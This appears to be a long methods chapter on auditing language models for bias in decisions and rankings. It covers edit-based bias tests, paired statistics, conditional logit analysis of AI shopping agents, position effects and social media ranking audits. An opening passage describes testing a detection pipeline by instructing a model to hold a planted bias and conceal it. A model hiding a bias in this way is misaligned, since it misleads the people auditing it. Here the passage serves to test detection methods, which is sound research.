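Arcuschin and colleagues tested their pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased. For each of 20 concepts from the loan task, they planted a bias in each direction and told the model either to hide it or to state it openly, which made 80 cases. The pipeline was supposed to report the hidden biases and drop the open ones. It handled 74 cases (92.5%) correctly, dropping all 40 open biases and detecting 34 of the 40 hidden ones, always with the right direction. It missed the other six because GPT-5 mini misclassified Gemma's responses as citing the attribute.

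These biases were far stronger than the ones in the table. The instructions told Gemma always to approve applicants with the attribute and always to reject the others, or the reverse. Such a rule is much easier to detect than a 3-point shift. Half of the cases tested only whether the pipeline would detect a bias that Gemma was told to mention. The 92.5% figure is good evidence that the steps work together, but weak evidence about how often the pipeline finds small, natural biases.

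Gemma 3 12B's preference for formal writing appeared in four of five loan audits run with different random seeds, and no two runs found opposite biases. For each of nine hiring concepts, GPT-4.1 mini also wrote three new sets of edits. The direction of each concept's effect never changed between sets, and its size typically varied by less than a percentage point. The size is still less certain than the direction, since the effect of Spanish ability on Gemma 3 12B was 2.6 points with one set of edits and 0.7 with another.

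### Edits that change too much

The published examples show that an edit can change more than the attribute being tested. In the casual version of a loan application for a holiday, the applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times". In the formal version, the holiday is "much-needed" and will let the applicant's family recharge. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one. Its decision may have depended on the tone or on the family's need for rest. Another edit added fluent Spanish to a résumé, but also added experience of translating documents.

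Because the filter accepts a concept when 75% of its pairs are clean, up to a quarter of the sampled pairs can have problems like these. If the unintended changes raised acceptance by 12 points in that quarter, the overall effect would be 3 points, about the size of a typical result. This problem is less likely to affect the gender results because most of those edits changed only names and pronouns.

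To follow up on Spanish, Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in French, German or Mandarin to the same résumés and tested 200 pairs for each language on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French changed it by −0.5 to 2.0 points, German by −2.5 to 1.0 and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5. A general preference for multilingual candidates would have raised acceptance more for French and German speakers. The researchers suspect an ethnic or cultural association, but none of the four languages passed the full set of tests in this experiment.

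Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that nobody can change an attribute in a text without also changing the words, so a model may be reacting to the new wording rather than the attribute. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Most of the changes after the gender swap would probably have followed any small edit.

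McNemar's test already deals with part of this objection. If a model is only sensitive to wording, its flips should go in both directions about equally often and cancel out. They won't cancel if the edits have a consistent side effect, such as when every formal version is also clearer. Yang and colleagues recommend a control in which a model paraphrases the original text, changing about the same share of the words as the edit did, because heavier paraphrasing causes more flips. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. To test formality, an auditor could rewrite each application just as heavily without changing its tone, then check whether those rewrites also raise the approval rate.

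This control can change an audit's conclusions. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a study that had found medical models to be sensitive to gender and writing style, only five of 120 tests remained significant. All five involved expressive language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender. A non-significant result doesn't prove that an attribute has no effect, particularly as the study had only 100 patient descriptions.

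### Missed effects and wide intervals

The pipeline's strict thresholds will make it miss many small effects. With 1,600 pairs, a flip rate of 20% and a threshold of 0.001, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. With 800 pairs, the effect has to be 6.5 points for the same chance. The average effect that Arcuschin and colleagues reported was 3.4 points. Lower flip rates made some of the smaller effects detectable, but the pipeline probably missed others of similar size.

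The experiment with fresh edits supports this. It included four concepts that the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs and five that it had not. On Gemma 3 12B, the average effect was 1.6 points for the flagged concepts and 2.0 for the others. Willingness to relocate, which the pipeline had not flagged, had an effect of 2.2 to 3.1 points.

Strict thresholds suppress borderline results, so the number of biases found is a lower bound. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but this is incorrect because effects that barely pass a strict test are more likely to be overestimates. In the formality example, a gap needs to be about 2.6 points to pass. If the true effect were 2 points, the pipeline would either miss it or report at least 2.6.

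Seventeen of the 52 reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though they passed a strict significance test. GPT-4.1's preference for women in loan decisions, for instance, was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. The intervals and the test differ because the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from unrelated applicants. McNemar's test takes into account that each pair describes the same applicant, which removes most of the variation.

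In the formality example, the paired interval runs from 2.0 to 5.0 points. If the model approves about half of the applications, the unpaired interval is about twice as wide, from 0.4 to 6.6 points. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* describes simulations in which ignoring the pairs made intervals up to 17% longer. Those simulations paired different people with similar characteristics, who had less in common than two versions of one résumé.

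Readers can correct the intervals when a paper gives p-values. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows how to calculate an interval from the effect and its p-value. For example, QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish was 4.0 points, with a published interval from 0.3 to 7.7, but the p-value of 0.0000006 implies a paired interval of about 2.4 to 5.6. The published intervals for a third of the findings include zero, but this is a poor reason to dismiss them, and the doubts about the edits are more serious.

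### From decisions to rankings

All of these results concern yes-or-no decisions about one applicant at a time. To apply the method to a ranking, an auditor can choose one target item in a candidate pool, write two versions of it, and run the ranking once with each. Every competing item has to stay the same in both runs. Otherwise the target could rise because a competing item's description got worse.

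The auditor also needs to control the order of the items. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates and found that being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in their rankings, though the data were too noisy to show that the difference was real. The auditor should therefore keep the target and its competitors in the same order in both runs of a pair, then shuffle them for the next pair so that the result doesn't depend on the target's position.

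The simplest outcome to record is whether the target makes the top k, and the auditor can use McNemar's test again to analyze it. Suppose that in 1,000 trials a post makes the top ten only in its formal version 60 times and only in its casual version 30 times. The effect is 3 points, the test statistic is 30²/90, or 10, and the p-value is 0.0016. That would be convincing if the auditor were testing a single concept, but it would fail the Bonferroni threshold for 60 concepts. Posts that rank far below the top ten will almost never make it in either version, so the auditor can get more information from the same number of trials by choosing targets that usually rank close to the cut-off.

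If the model ranks the whole pool, the auditor can also use the target's change in rank. Yashwant and colleagues apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to these changes. The test numbers the changes from smallest to largest and compares the sum of the numbers for rises with the sum for falls, so larger changes count for more. In their illustration, with 100 basic candidates and five jobs, the share of candidates who remained in the top k was within tolerance for every demographic edit, but the average size of the rank changes gave some borderline results. The two measures can disagree because a candidate can move many places without entering or leaving the top k.

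An average of rank changes that ignores their direction measures instability, not favouritism, so auditors need to keep the plus and minus signs to find out who benefits. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) gives an example, using search models that compare texts piece by piece. The researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another. The order changed even though the candidates' names never differed from one another. Candidates moved 0.81 places on average in pools of ten, 1.60 in pools of 20 and 4.15 in pools of 50. Each figure is about 8% of the pool size, so auditors should take pool size into account before comparing rank changes between studies.

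Putting both versions of an item in the same pool to see which ranks higher may produce only ties. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of a profile under names associated with different races and allowed them to declare ties. The models tied the candidates every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

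The researchers got usable rankings by mixing profiles of different quality. Across the lists, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models never tied these candidates, and they described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. To check the method's sensitivity, the researchers planted disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 places as 0.48 and one of 0.1 places as 0.08. The interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method couldn't reliably detect gaps that small.

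When profiles are mixed, one group may get better applications than another. This happened in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, where changing the wording of the instructions appeared to produce a gap of −0.32 for Black applicants. Black applicants' names had ended up on weaker applications, and the gap shrank to −0.01 when the researchers compared similar applications. Changing one target in an otherwise fixed pool avoids this problem because both versions in each pair come from the same application.

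Rankings also differ from separate decisions because one item can rise only if another falls. If a formal rewrite moves a post up one place, a competitor drops one place. The gap between them changes by two places, so using that gap to measure the effect would double its apparent size. The auditor should instead compare the post's rank with and without the rewrite.

When a ranking has a fixed number of top places, an effect measured on one item doesn't show what would happen if everyone made the same change. A formal rewrite might raise one post's chance of reaching the top ten from 10% to 15% while the other 99 posts stay casual. If all 100 authors rewrote their posts, ten would still be selected, and the average chance would still be 10%. The effect can also depend on the competitors, since formal writing may stand out less in a pool that is already formal. An auditor therefore needs to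 test many pools and calculate uncertainty across them, because repeated trials with one pool are not independent. This takes a lot of compute, since the model has to read all 100 posts twice to compare one post with its rewrite.

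## Estimating what a ranking rewards from many trials

Testing one post at a time is slow. An auditor can learn more from each ranking by randomly varying every item in the pool and using a statistical model to separate the effects. The auditor can also leave the items unchanged, record how they naturally differ, and look for features that make selection more likely. Both designs need many rankings and a way to describe how an item's chance of selection depends on the rest of the pool.

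### The conditional logit

The standard tool is the conditional logit. It gives each item i a score V, and the item's chance of being chosen from a pool of n items is:

P(i) = exp(V_i) ÷ [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_n)]

V_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + …

Each x is an attribute of the item, such as its price or position, and each β is a coefficient that measures how much that attribute affects the model's choice. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Adding b to an item's score multiplies its odds (the chance that the model picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't) by exp(b). A coefficient of 0 therefore means the attribute has no effect, and a coefficient of 0.69 means that a one-unit increase in the attribute doubles the odds.

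A conditional logit estimates which features predict a choice by comparing each item only with others in the same pool. Treating every item as a separate yes-or-no case would be simpler, but it would count a page of eight products as eight independent outcomes, although the model picked one and rejected the other seven in a single decision. It would also leave out the effect of a product's rivals. A $20 toothpaste may be picked often beside $36 ones and rarely beside $5 ones.

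The auditor can treat a top-ten list as a series of choices, in which the model picks the first post from 100, the second from the remaining 99, and so on. The probability of the list is the product of the probabilities of the ten choices. This method uses the order as well as the selection, so it makes sense only if the order reflects the model's preferences.

Repeated rankings of one pool are not independent either, so the auditor can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pools and refitting the model each time. If the same posts or authors appear in many pools, the calculation must also account for this overlap.

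The formula also assumes that the ratio between two items' chances stays the same whatever else is in the pool. If a model chooses equally often between a red kettle and a blue one, and a second, identical blue kettle is added, the formula gives each kettle a third of the choices. More plausibly, the red kettle would keep its half and the two blue ones would split the other half. The passage about sea urchins also breaks this assumption, because it looked relevant only beside a passage about otters. Testing the fitted formula on pools that were not used to fit it can show how much such cases affect its predictions.

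### Shopping agents and randomised products

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues used this approach on a mock shopping site in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical customer. They used 500 randomised scenarios for each of eight product categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

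In every scenario, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added tags marking products as advertisements ("Sponsored"), endorsed by the shop ("Overall Pick"), or low in stock. The conditional logit included a separate term for each product to account for whatever stayed fixed, such as its brand and title.

For GPT-4.1, the coefficients were 1.045 for the top row and 1.122, 0.019 and −0.013 for the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, with coefficients of zero. If all eight products are identical, only these coefficients affect the choice. The top-left product scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and exp(2.167) is 8.73. The bottom-right product scores 0, and exp(0) is 1. The eight exponentials add up to 23.36, so the model picks the top-left product 8.73/23.36, or 37%, of the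 time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Without position effects, it would pick each product 12.5% of the time.

The same calculation for all three models gives very different patterns:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
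| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

The position where GPT-4.1 most favors a product is slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor who assumed that all three models prefer whatever comes first would have been wrong about two of them.

The table compares the other effects by showing the new chance of selection, after each change, for a product that starts at 10%.

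| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

Most shoppers would also prefer cheaper and better-rated products, and an endorsement from the shop may be a reasonable clue to quality. The penalty for "Sponsored" applies to a product in a fixed position, but advertisers often pay for a better position as well, so an advertisement could still help them overall.

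Dividing an effect's coefficient by the size of the coefficient on log price converts the effect into an equivalent price change. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row offsets a price increase of exp(1.045/1.612) − 1, or 91%, compared with 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are partly extrapolation, because the random factor that multiplied each price exceeded 2 only about 1% of the time.

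The coefficients also leave out products that a model never chose. Lowering such a product's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best and the software drops the product. In a text-only version of the experiment, the published counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4 never chose 15 of the 64 products, whatever their position, price or tags. Auditors should list these products separately, because a preference that strong could be the most important finding of an audit.

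Position effects persisted in the text-only version, which replaced the screenshot with a numbered list, so errors in reading the image cannot explain them. If the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The endorsement had an even larger effect than it had with screenshots, raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%.

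### After an update, and after an instruction

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The coefficient for the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. With identical products, this would raise the top row's share of purchases from 48% to 64%. The effect changed direction, although it had been close to zero in the preview version.

The update also changed which products sold, though the products themselves had not changed. The most popular office lamp and the most popular toilet paper both lost their lead to another brand, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of its category's sales. Even under the same name, Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the top row rose from 0.344 in August to 0.659 in late September, while the other two models' coefficients barely changed. Audit results therefore need a date as well as a model name.

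Besbes and colleagues then told the models not to be influenced by a product's position. The table shows the share of purchases that would go to the top row if the products were identical.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 75% | 66% |
| Ignore position | 74% | 73% | 60% |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 65% | 65% | 45% |

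The instruction reduced the bias only slightly. The researchers call the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 not significant, but Claude's coefficient fell by 0.21, about 3.3 times its standard error, so a small effect is likely. Adding that the user was price sensitive reduced the bias more. It also nearly eliminated the benefit of the "Overall Pick" tag for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Models may rely more on position and endorsements when their task is vague.

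Besbes and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differed between models, and the models still penalised sponsored products and favoured endorsed ones.

### Rewriting a title

The main experiment could not measure the effect of titles because the product terms in the conditional logit absorbed it, so the researchers ran a separate one. They picked one product in each category and gave GPT-4.1 its features, a screenshot of the page and each competitor's sales. They asked it to improve the title without inventing anything, then tested the old and new titles on the same 200 shuffled pages.

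The new titles raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change was not significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer. In the other six, it ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points.

One of the six was a desk mat. Its old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and included its non-slip and waterproof features further on. The new title described it as large and put those features near the front. The mat's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

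This experiment shows that the new title caused the increase, but not which part of it did. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the word "large", the order of the features or the shorter text. An auditor could test each of these candidate concepts separately. GPT-4.1 wrote the title, so it may also have favored its own style.

### Longer pools and more reasoning

Position effects may be stronger when a model chooses from 100 posts. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth et al., 2026) gave open models questions with between 5 and 160 options, one of them correct. As the list grew, the models increasingly chose options near its beginning and became worse at finding a correct answer placed late. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did not reproduce the decline, so the number of competing options seems to matter more than prompt length. Combining answers from several shuffled orders raised Llama 3.1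 8B's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between positions A and D. Without reasoning, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for the small Qwen3 1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by position. But when the questions were in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even when it was prompted to think step by step.

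These questions have right answers, so a model that works them out doesn't need to rely on position. A model choosing between two similar kettles has less to work out. Still, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) also found, in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. Besbes and colleagues had switched reasoning off in their 2025 experiments, so their figures probably overstate position effects in agents that reason before they buy.

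An auditor can't assume that reasoning has eliminated position bias in a particular ranker, so the safest course is still to shuffle every pool and include position in the fitted model. Even then, a strong position effect adds noise. If a model took most of its choices from the first 20 posts, the auditor would learn little about what it rewards in the other 80.

### Putting a price on a cue

A choice rate can't exceed 100%, so strong effects are hard to compare. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, then added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the cue's price equivalent.

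The study ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The price equivalents of six cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, although these cues looked equally powerful at equal prices, where each won at least 95% of the time.

Position bias can look like indifference to the cue. Suppose a model always picks the first product. If the product with the cue comes first in half the trials, it wins 50% of the time, as it would if the model chose at random. Separating the trials by position reveals the bias, because the product wins every time it comes first and never when it comes second.

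These premiums are far smaller than the 65% to 138% that Besbes and colleagues calculated for the "Overall Pick" tag. The studies used different cues and models, and also different pools of products. When two products differ only in a cue and a price, even a small price difference stands out. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found this pattern with ABxLab, a tool from MIT Media Lab that alters web pages before an agent sees them. Price affected the agents' choices much more when the products had the same rating.

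A basic conditional logit can't capture this because it gives price one coefficient, whatever the ratings. The auditor can add a term that lets the price effect vary with the difference in ratings. Without that term, the price equivalent of a cue is an average over the pools in the experiment and may be far off in other pools.

### Recording natural variation

Social media posts don't have a price or rating that an auditor can easily randomise, so *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) left posts unchanged and compared those that models selected with the pools they came from. It was published in April, before the audit with verified author demographics. It tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5,000 posts from each of Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit.

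In each trial, a model was given 100 random posts, each cut to 200 characters, and returned its top ten. It received no information about authors, likes or shares. Five of the six prompts were for ranking posts by a single criterion, which was either interest to a general audience, popularity, engagement, informativeness or likelihood of causing debate. The sixth was just "Rank these posts." Three models, three platforms and six prompts gave 54 conditions, with 100 trials each.

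The paper describes this as 540,000 top-ten selections, but that number counts the posts shown. The 5,400 rankings produced only 54,000 selections. The random draw depended only on the trial number, so every model and prompt appears to have received the same 100 pools from each platform. This makes comparisons between models and prompts more precise, but the results come from only about 300 different pools.

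The researchers measured 13 features of each post, including sentiment, toxicity, topic, average word length and the presence of a link. Three were author characteristics that language models had inferred, for Twitter/X only. For numerical features, they calculated the difference between selected posts and the pool in standard deviations, d, and converted it to a share of variation explained:

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

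Polarisation had the highest average, 0.055, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. Topic came next at 0.023, then toxicity at 0.017. The difference in polarisation was significant in 53 of the 54 conditions.

Polarisation's lead over topic comes partly from the formula used to calculate its R². The 4 in that formula is correct only for two groups of equal size, but the pool was ten times as large as the selection. For categories such as topic, the researchers used a measure that accounts for group sizes. With the actual sizes, the 4 becomes about 12 and polarisation's R² falls to about 0.02, roughly level with topic.

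Pagan and colleagues also trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict which posts the models had selected, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions. Polarisation again came first, with an average importance of 0.12, ahead of topic at 0.09 and toxicity at 0.07. These figures describe the forest rather than the language models, and when two features carry much the same information, the forest can split the importance between them almost arbitrarily.

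That is a serious problem here, because the same classifier produced both the polarisation scores and the topic labels. The news column below covers posts labelled "news and social concern", and the changes are averages over the models and prompts.

| Platform | Average polarisation score in the pool | Share of news in the pool | Change in polarisation score among selected posts | Change in share of news |
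|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter/X | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 0.82 | +0.10 | +0.11 |

The two measures are almost identical on every platform, which suggests that the polarisation score mostly reflects whether a post is about news. The audit is good evidence that these models selected more news and fewer posts about daily life, but much weaker evidence that they would choose an angry post about a tax bill over a calm one. The changes on Bluesky and Reddit may be smaller because news already made up about 80% of those pools and had less room to grow.

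### How the prompt changed the selection

The prompt had a large effect on several features. When asked for engaging posts, Claude raised the average toxicity score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.14 and Gemini raised it by 0.12. When asked for informative posts, both lowered it by about 0.10. GPT-4o mini moved in the same directions, but by less. Requests for engaging posts also produced the most negative selections.

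The prompt "Rank these posts" states no goal, but it increased the polarisation score by 0.21, second only to the request for posts that would cause debate (0.23), so it isn't a neutral baseline. Without a stated goal, the models apparently applied their own criteria. The request for popular posts produced the smallest differences from the pool overall.

The paper's detailed results contain exceptions to the claim in its abstract that models amplified polarisation in every configuration. On Twitter/X, Claude and Gemini selected posts that were slightly less polarised than average when asked for posts of general interest. An auditor should therefore test the prompt the product uses, or several plausible ones if it is secret.

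Few auditors would think to check word length, but selected posts had longer words on all three platforms, by 0.19 letters per word on Twitter/X, 0.14 on Reddit and 0.08 on Bluesky. The preference was strongest for informative posts and almost disappeared or reversed for popular ones.

### What each design can establish

Word length also shows why natural variation can mislead. Suppose a model selects posts only by topic, choosing 16% of news posts and 4% of posts about daily life from a pool with equal numbers of each. Long words appear in 70% of the news posts and 30% of the others. The model will then select 12.4% of posts with long words (0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 4%) and 7.6% of the rest, although word length has no effect on its choices.

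Adding topic to the conditional logit would remove this false effect if the topic labels are accurate. If the labels are crude, some of topic's influence will still appear to come from word length. The auditor also has to think of controlling for topic. Text length, tone, the author's education and the presence of a link could all create similar false effects, and no list of controls is certain to be complete.

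Randomisation avoids the problem. Besbes and colleagues assigned the "Sponsored" tag at random, so sponsored products were no worse on average than the others, and the tag must have caused the drop in sales. However, the results cover only what the researchers chose to vary. Their main table omits titles, although a new title could change sales by more than 20 points.

Random changes can also produce combinations that rarely occur in practice, such as a leading brand with a poor rating, and a model may react differently to those. Natural pools have realistic combinations, but some combinations may be too rare to separate the effects of two features. For example, if nearly every polarising post is about news, even thousands of rankings won't show how the model treats polarising posts about gardening.

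### From a correlation to an experiment

Rankings of natural posts are reusable, so an auditor can start with them and keep adding features. The auditor first fits a conditional logit to half of the pools, including position and every feature that is quick to calculate. Adding features from a sparse autoencoder can cover attributes that nobody has named. The auditor then checks which features also predict choices in the other half. If a post appears in several pools, all copies should stay in the same half, or the logit may seem to predict well because it was fitted to the same post.

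It also helps to fit the model with and without closely related features. If the effect of word length disappears once topic is included, topic is the better candidate to test first. If both effects remain, both are worth testing. Since the aim at this stage is to choose what to test, a feature with an uncertain but possibly large effect is worth including.

The experiment can then vary the surviving features across whole pools. To test word length, the auditor would write two versions of each post with the same meaning and overall length, one using longer words and the other shorter ones. A coin toss decides which version of each post goes into a pool. In a pool of 100, about 50 posts will have the longer words, and the conditional logit estimates how much those words change a post's chances. One reading of the pool provides evidence about all 100 posts.

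The same method could settle the question about polarisation. An auditor could write a calm and an angry version of each news post and randomise which one the model sees. If the angry versions ranked no higher, the model would appear to favour polarising content only because it favours news.

Randomised experiments can also suggest new candidate biases. In the shopping study, each product's own term measures how popular it was after accounting for position, price, ratings, reviews and tags. An auditor could read the titles of the products with the highest and lowest values and look for patterns. With eight products in a category, almost any pattern could be a coincidence, so this works better with hundreds of items.

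## Characterising a confirmed bias

Before deciding what to do about an attribute that affects a ranking, investigators need to find out how large the effect is, which direction it goes, who gains and loses, how the attribute produces it and when it occurs. They then need to judge whether the attribute is a legitimate reason to rank one item above another. A fix can fail if it targets the wrong mechanism. For example, if older authors rank higher because they write more about the news, hiding authors' ages from the model won't remove their advantage.

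The most detailed example is a study by Pagan and colleagues, published in November 2026. It uses 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people on a panel run by the polling company YouGov. They had reported their own gender, age, race, ideology, party, education, income, marital status and religiosity, so the researchers did not have to guess these nine attributes from the posts.

The researchers sorted the posts by date and divided them into 100 pools of 100. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the top ten in each pool, using the six prompts from their April audit. They also varied what the models saw:

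| Level | Information shown with each post |
|---|---|
| Text | None |
| Author | The author's followers, accounts followed, number of posts and likes given |
| Post | The date, likes and retweets |
| Platform | Everything in the author and post levels |
| Demographics | Everything in the platform level, plus the nine survey attributes |

Three models, six prompts and five levels make 90 conditions, and ranking 100 pools in each condition gives 9,000 rankings. Every condition used the same pools, so differences between conditions can't come from differences in the posts. But the 9,000 rankings cover only 100 pools and 1,000 authors.

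### Size, direction and who loses

With text alone, the prompt "Rank these posts" produced a skew towards news and social issues, whose share was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts the models selected than among those they passed over. This category made up 34.7% of all the posts, so it must have made up about 60% of the selected posts and 32% of the rest.

The skews for groups of authors are much smaller. The table gives typical figures across models and prompts, again from text alone. The last column converts each skew into the chance that a group member's post reaches the top ten, assuming each group's share of the posts equals its share of the panel. With no skew, the chance would be 10%.

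| Authors | Share of panel | Skew (points) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20.4% | +3.8 | 11.7% |
| Centre | 31.3% | −4.9 | 8.6% |
| Centre-right | 17.2% | −2.4 | 8.7% |
| Right | 10.4% | +2.6 | 12.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 | 11.8% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 15.7% | −2.7 | 8.5% |
| Black | 8.6% | −2.1 | 7.8% |

Centrists have the largest skew, but Black authors lose more per post, because a loss of 2.1 points is large for a group that makes up 8.6% of the panel. Their chance of selection is about 76% of everyone else's. In American hiring cases, a ratio below 80% is a common warning sign. Right-leaning authors gain slightly more per post than left-leaning ones, although their skew is smaller. An audit should therefore report both the skew and the change in each group's chances.

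The choice of groups to compare also affects what an audit finds. An auditor who compared only left and right would find a gap of 1.2 points and might conclude that the models were politically balanced, but would miss that centrists fare worse than both.

Averages can also hide disagreement between models. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o mini mildly favoured posts by women. All three under-represented Black authors, by between 1.6 and 2.7 points. The estimates for small groups are uncertain because the panel included about 86 Black authors and only 17 Asian authors. A few Asian authors who post mostly about politics could produce an apparent preference for Asian authors in all three models.

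### Three routes into the ranking

The five levels of information let Pagan and colleagues separate three ways in which a group can gain or lose visibility.

The first is a preference for certain content. Besides news, the models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and were less likely to select posts that mentioned another user. Some groups write more of the favoured content than others. News made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. Suppose a ranker had no information about authors' ages and considered only whether a post was news, favouring news as strongly as these models did under "Rank these posts". Older authors would then have an 11.5% chance of selection and the youngest 7.9%. The resulting skew towards older authors would be about 3 points, close to the 3.5 that the researchers measured across all six prompts.

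The second route is engagement, which the models used to select posts when they were given likes and retweets. The share of variation in selection associated with likes (R²) rose from 0.003 to 0.023, and the average number of likes on a selected post rose from 2.8 to 7.8. Showing likes also favoured authors with large followings, even when follower counts were hidden, because popular accounts get more likes. The average selected author had about 57,000 followers when the models had only text and about 116,000 when they also had engagement data. A few huge accounts dominate these averages, as the median author on the panel had 133 followers.

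Adding engagement and account figures usually increased existing skews, with some exceptions, such as older authors, who lost part of their advantage. A group that already receives less attention gets fewer likes, and a ranker that uses likes will then give it less attention again.

Stated identity, the third route, changed most groups' skews comparatively little. But the researchers always added the nine survey attributes on top of the engagement and account figures. They did not test text plus identity alone, so the study can't show how much identity would matter to a ranker without engagement data. It is also unusual for a model to receive someone's identity as nine labels attached to every post.

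The importance of each route depended on the prompt. To get a total, the researchers took each group's skew from text alone and added the sizes of the changes at the two later steps. When they asked for posts that would cause debate, text accounted for 72% of the total, engagement and account figures for 15%, and identity for 13%. When they asked for engaging posts, text accounted for 29%, engagement and account figures for 58%, and identity again for 13%. Random variation between runs inflates the two later shares, because a chance movement in either direction counts as a change.

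These routes need different fixes. Removing names and ages can affect only the third. Hiding likes would remove the second, and would help much more with a prompt for engaging posts than with one for debate. Neither fix would change a preference for news.

### Testing for proxies

To find out how much of the author skew came through content, Pagan and colleagues fitted a conditional logit to the text-only rankings twice. The first version included only author attributes, and the second added topic, length, sentiment and other features of the posts. If the skew comes through content, the coefficients for author attributes should shrink in the second version.

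Across the three models, 78 coefficients were significant in the first version. Adding content reduced them by a median of 32.8%. Most remained significant, but 25 did not, and three changed sign. Claude's coefficient for male authors, for example, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The advantages for authors aged 65 and over and for left-leaning authors remained significant in all three models, while the disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only in Claude.

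The coefficients for right-leaning authors were no longer significant in any model. Content seems to explain the advantage these authors had, since the paper's own figures show that the models over-represented them. The paper instead describes the result as evidence that content explains much of the models' "aversion" to them.

It is tempting to read the 32.8% as the share of bias that content caused. There are several reasons not to:

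- **Missing features.** The topic classifier has 18 categories and puts a local crime report and an argument about tax in the same one. Better measures of content might explain more of the skew, and the measured features may get credit for unmeasured ones, as word length can for topic.
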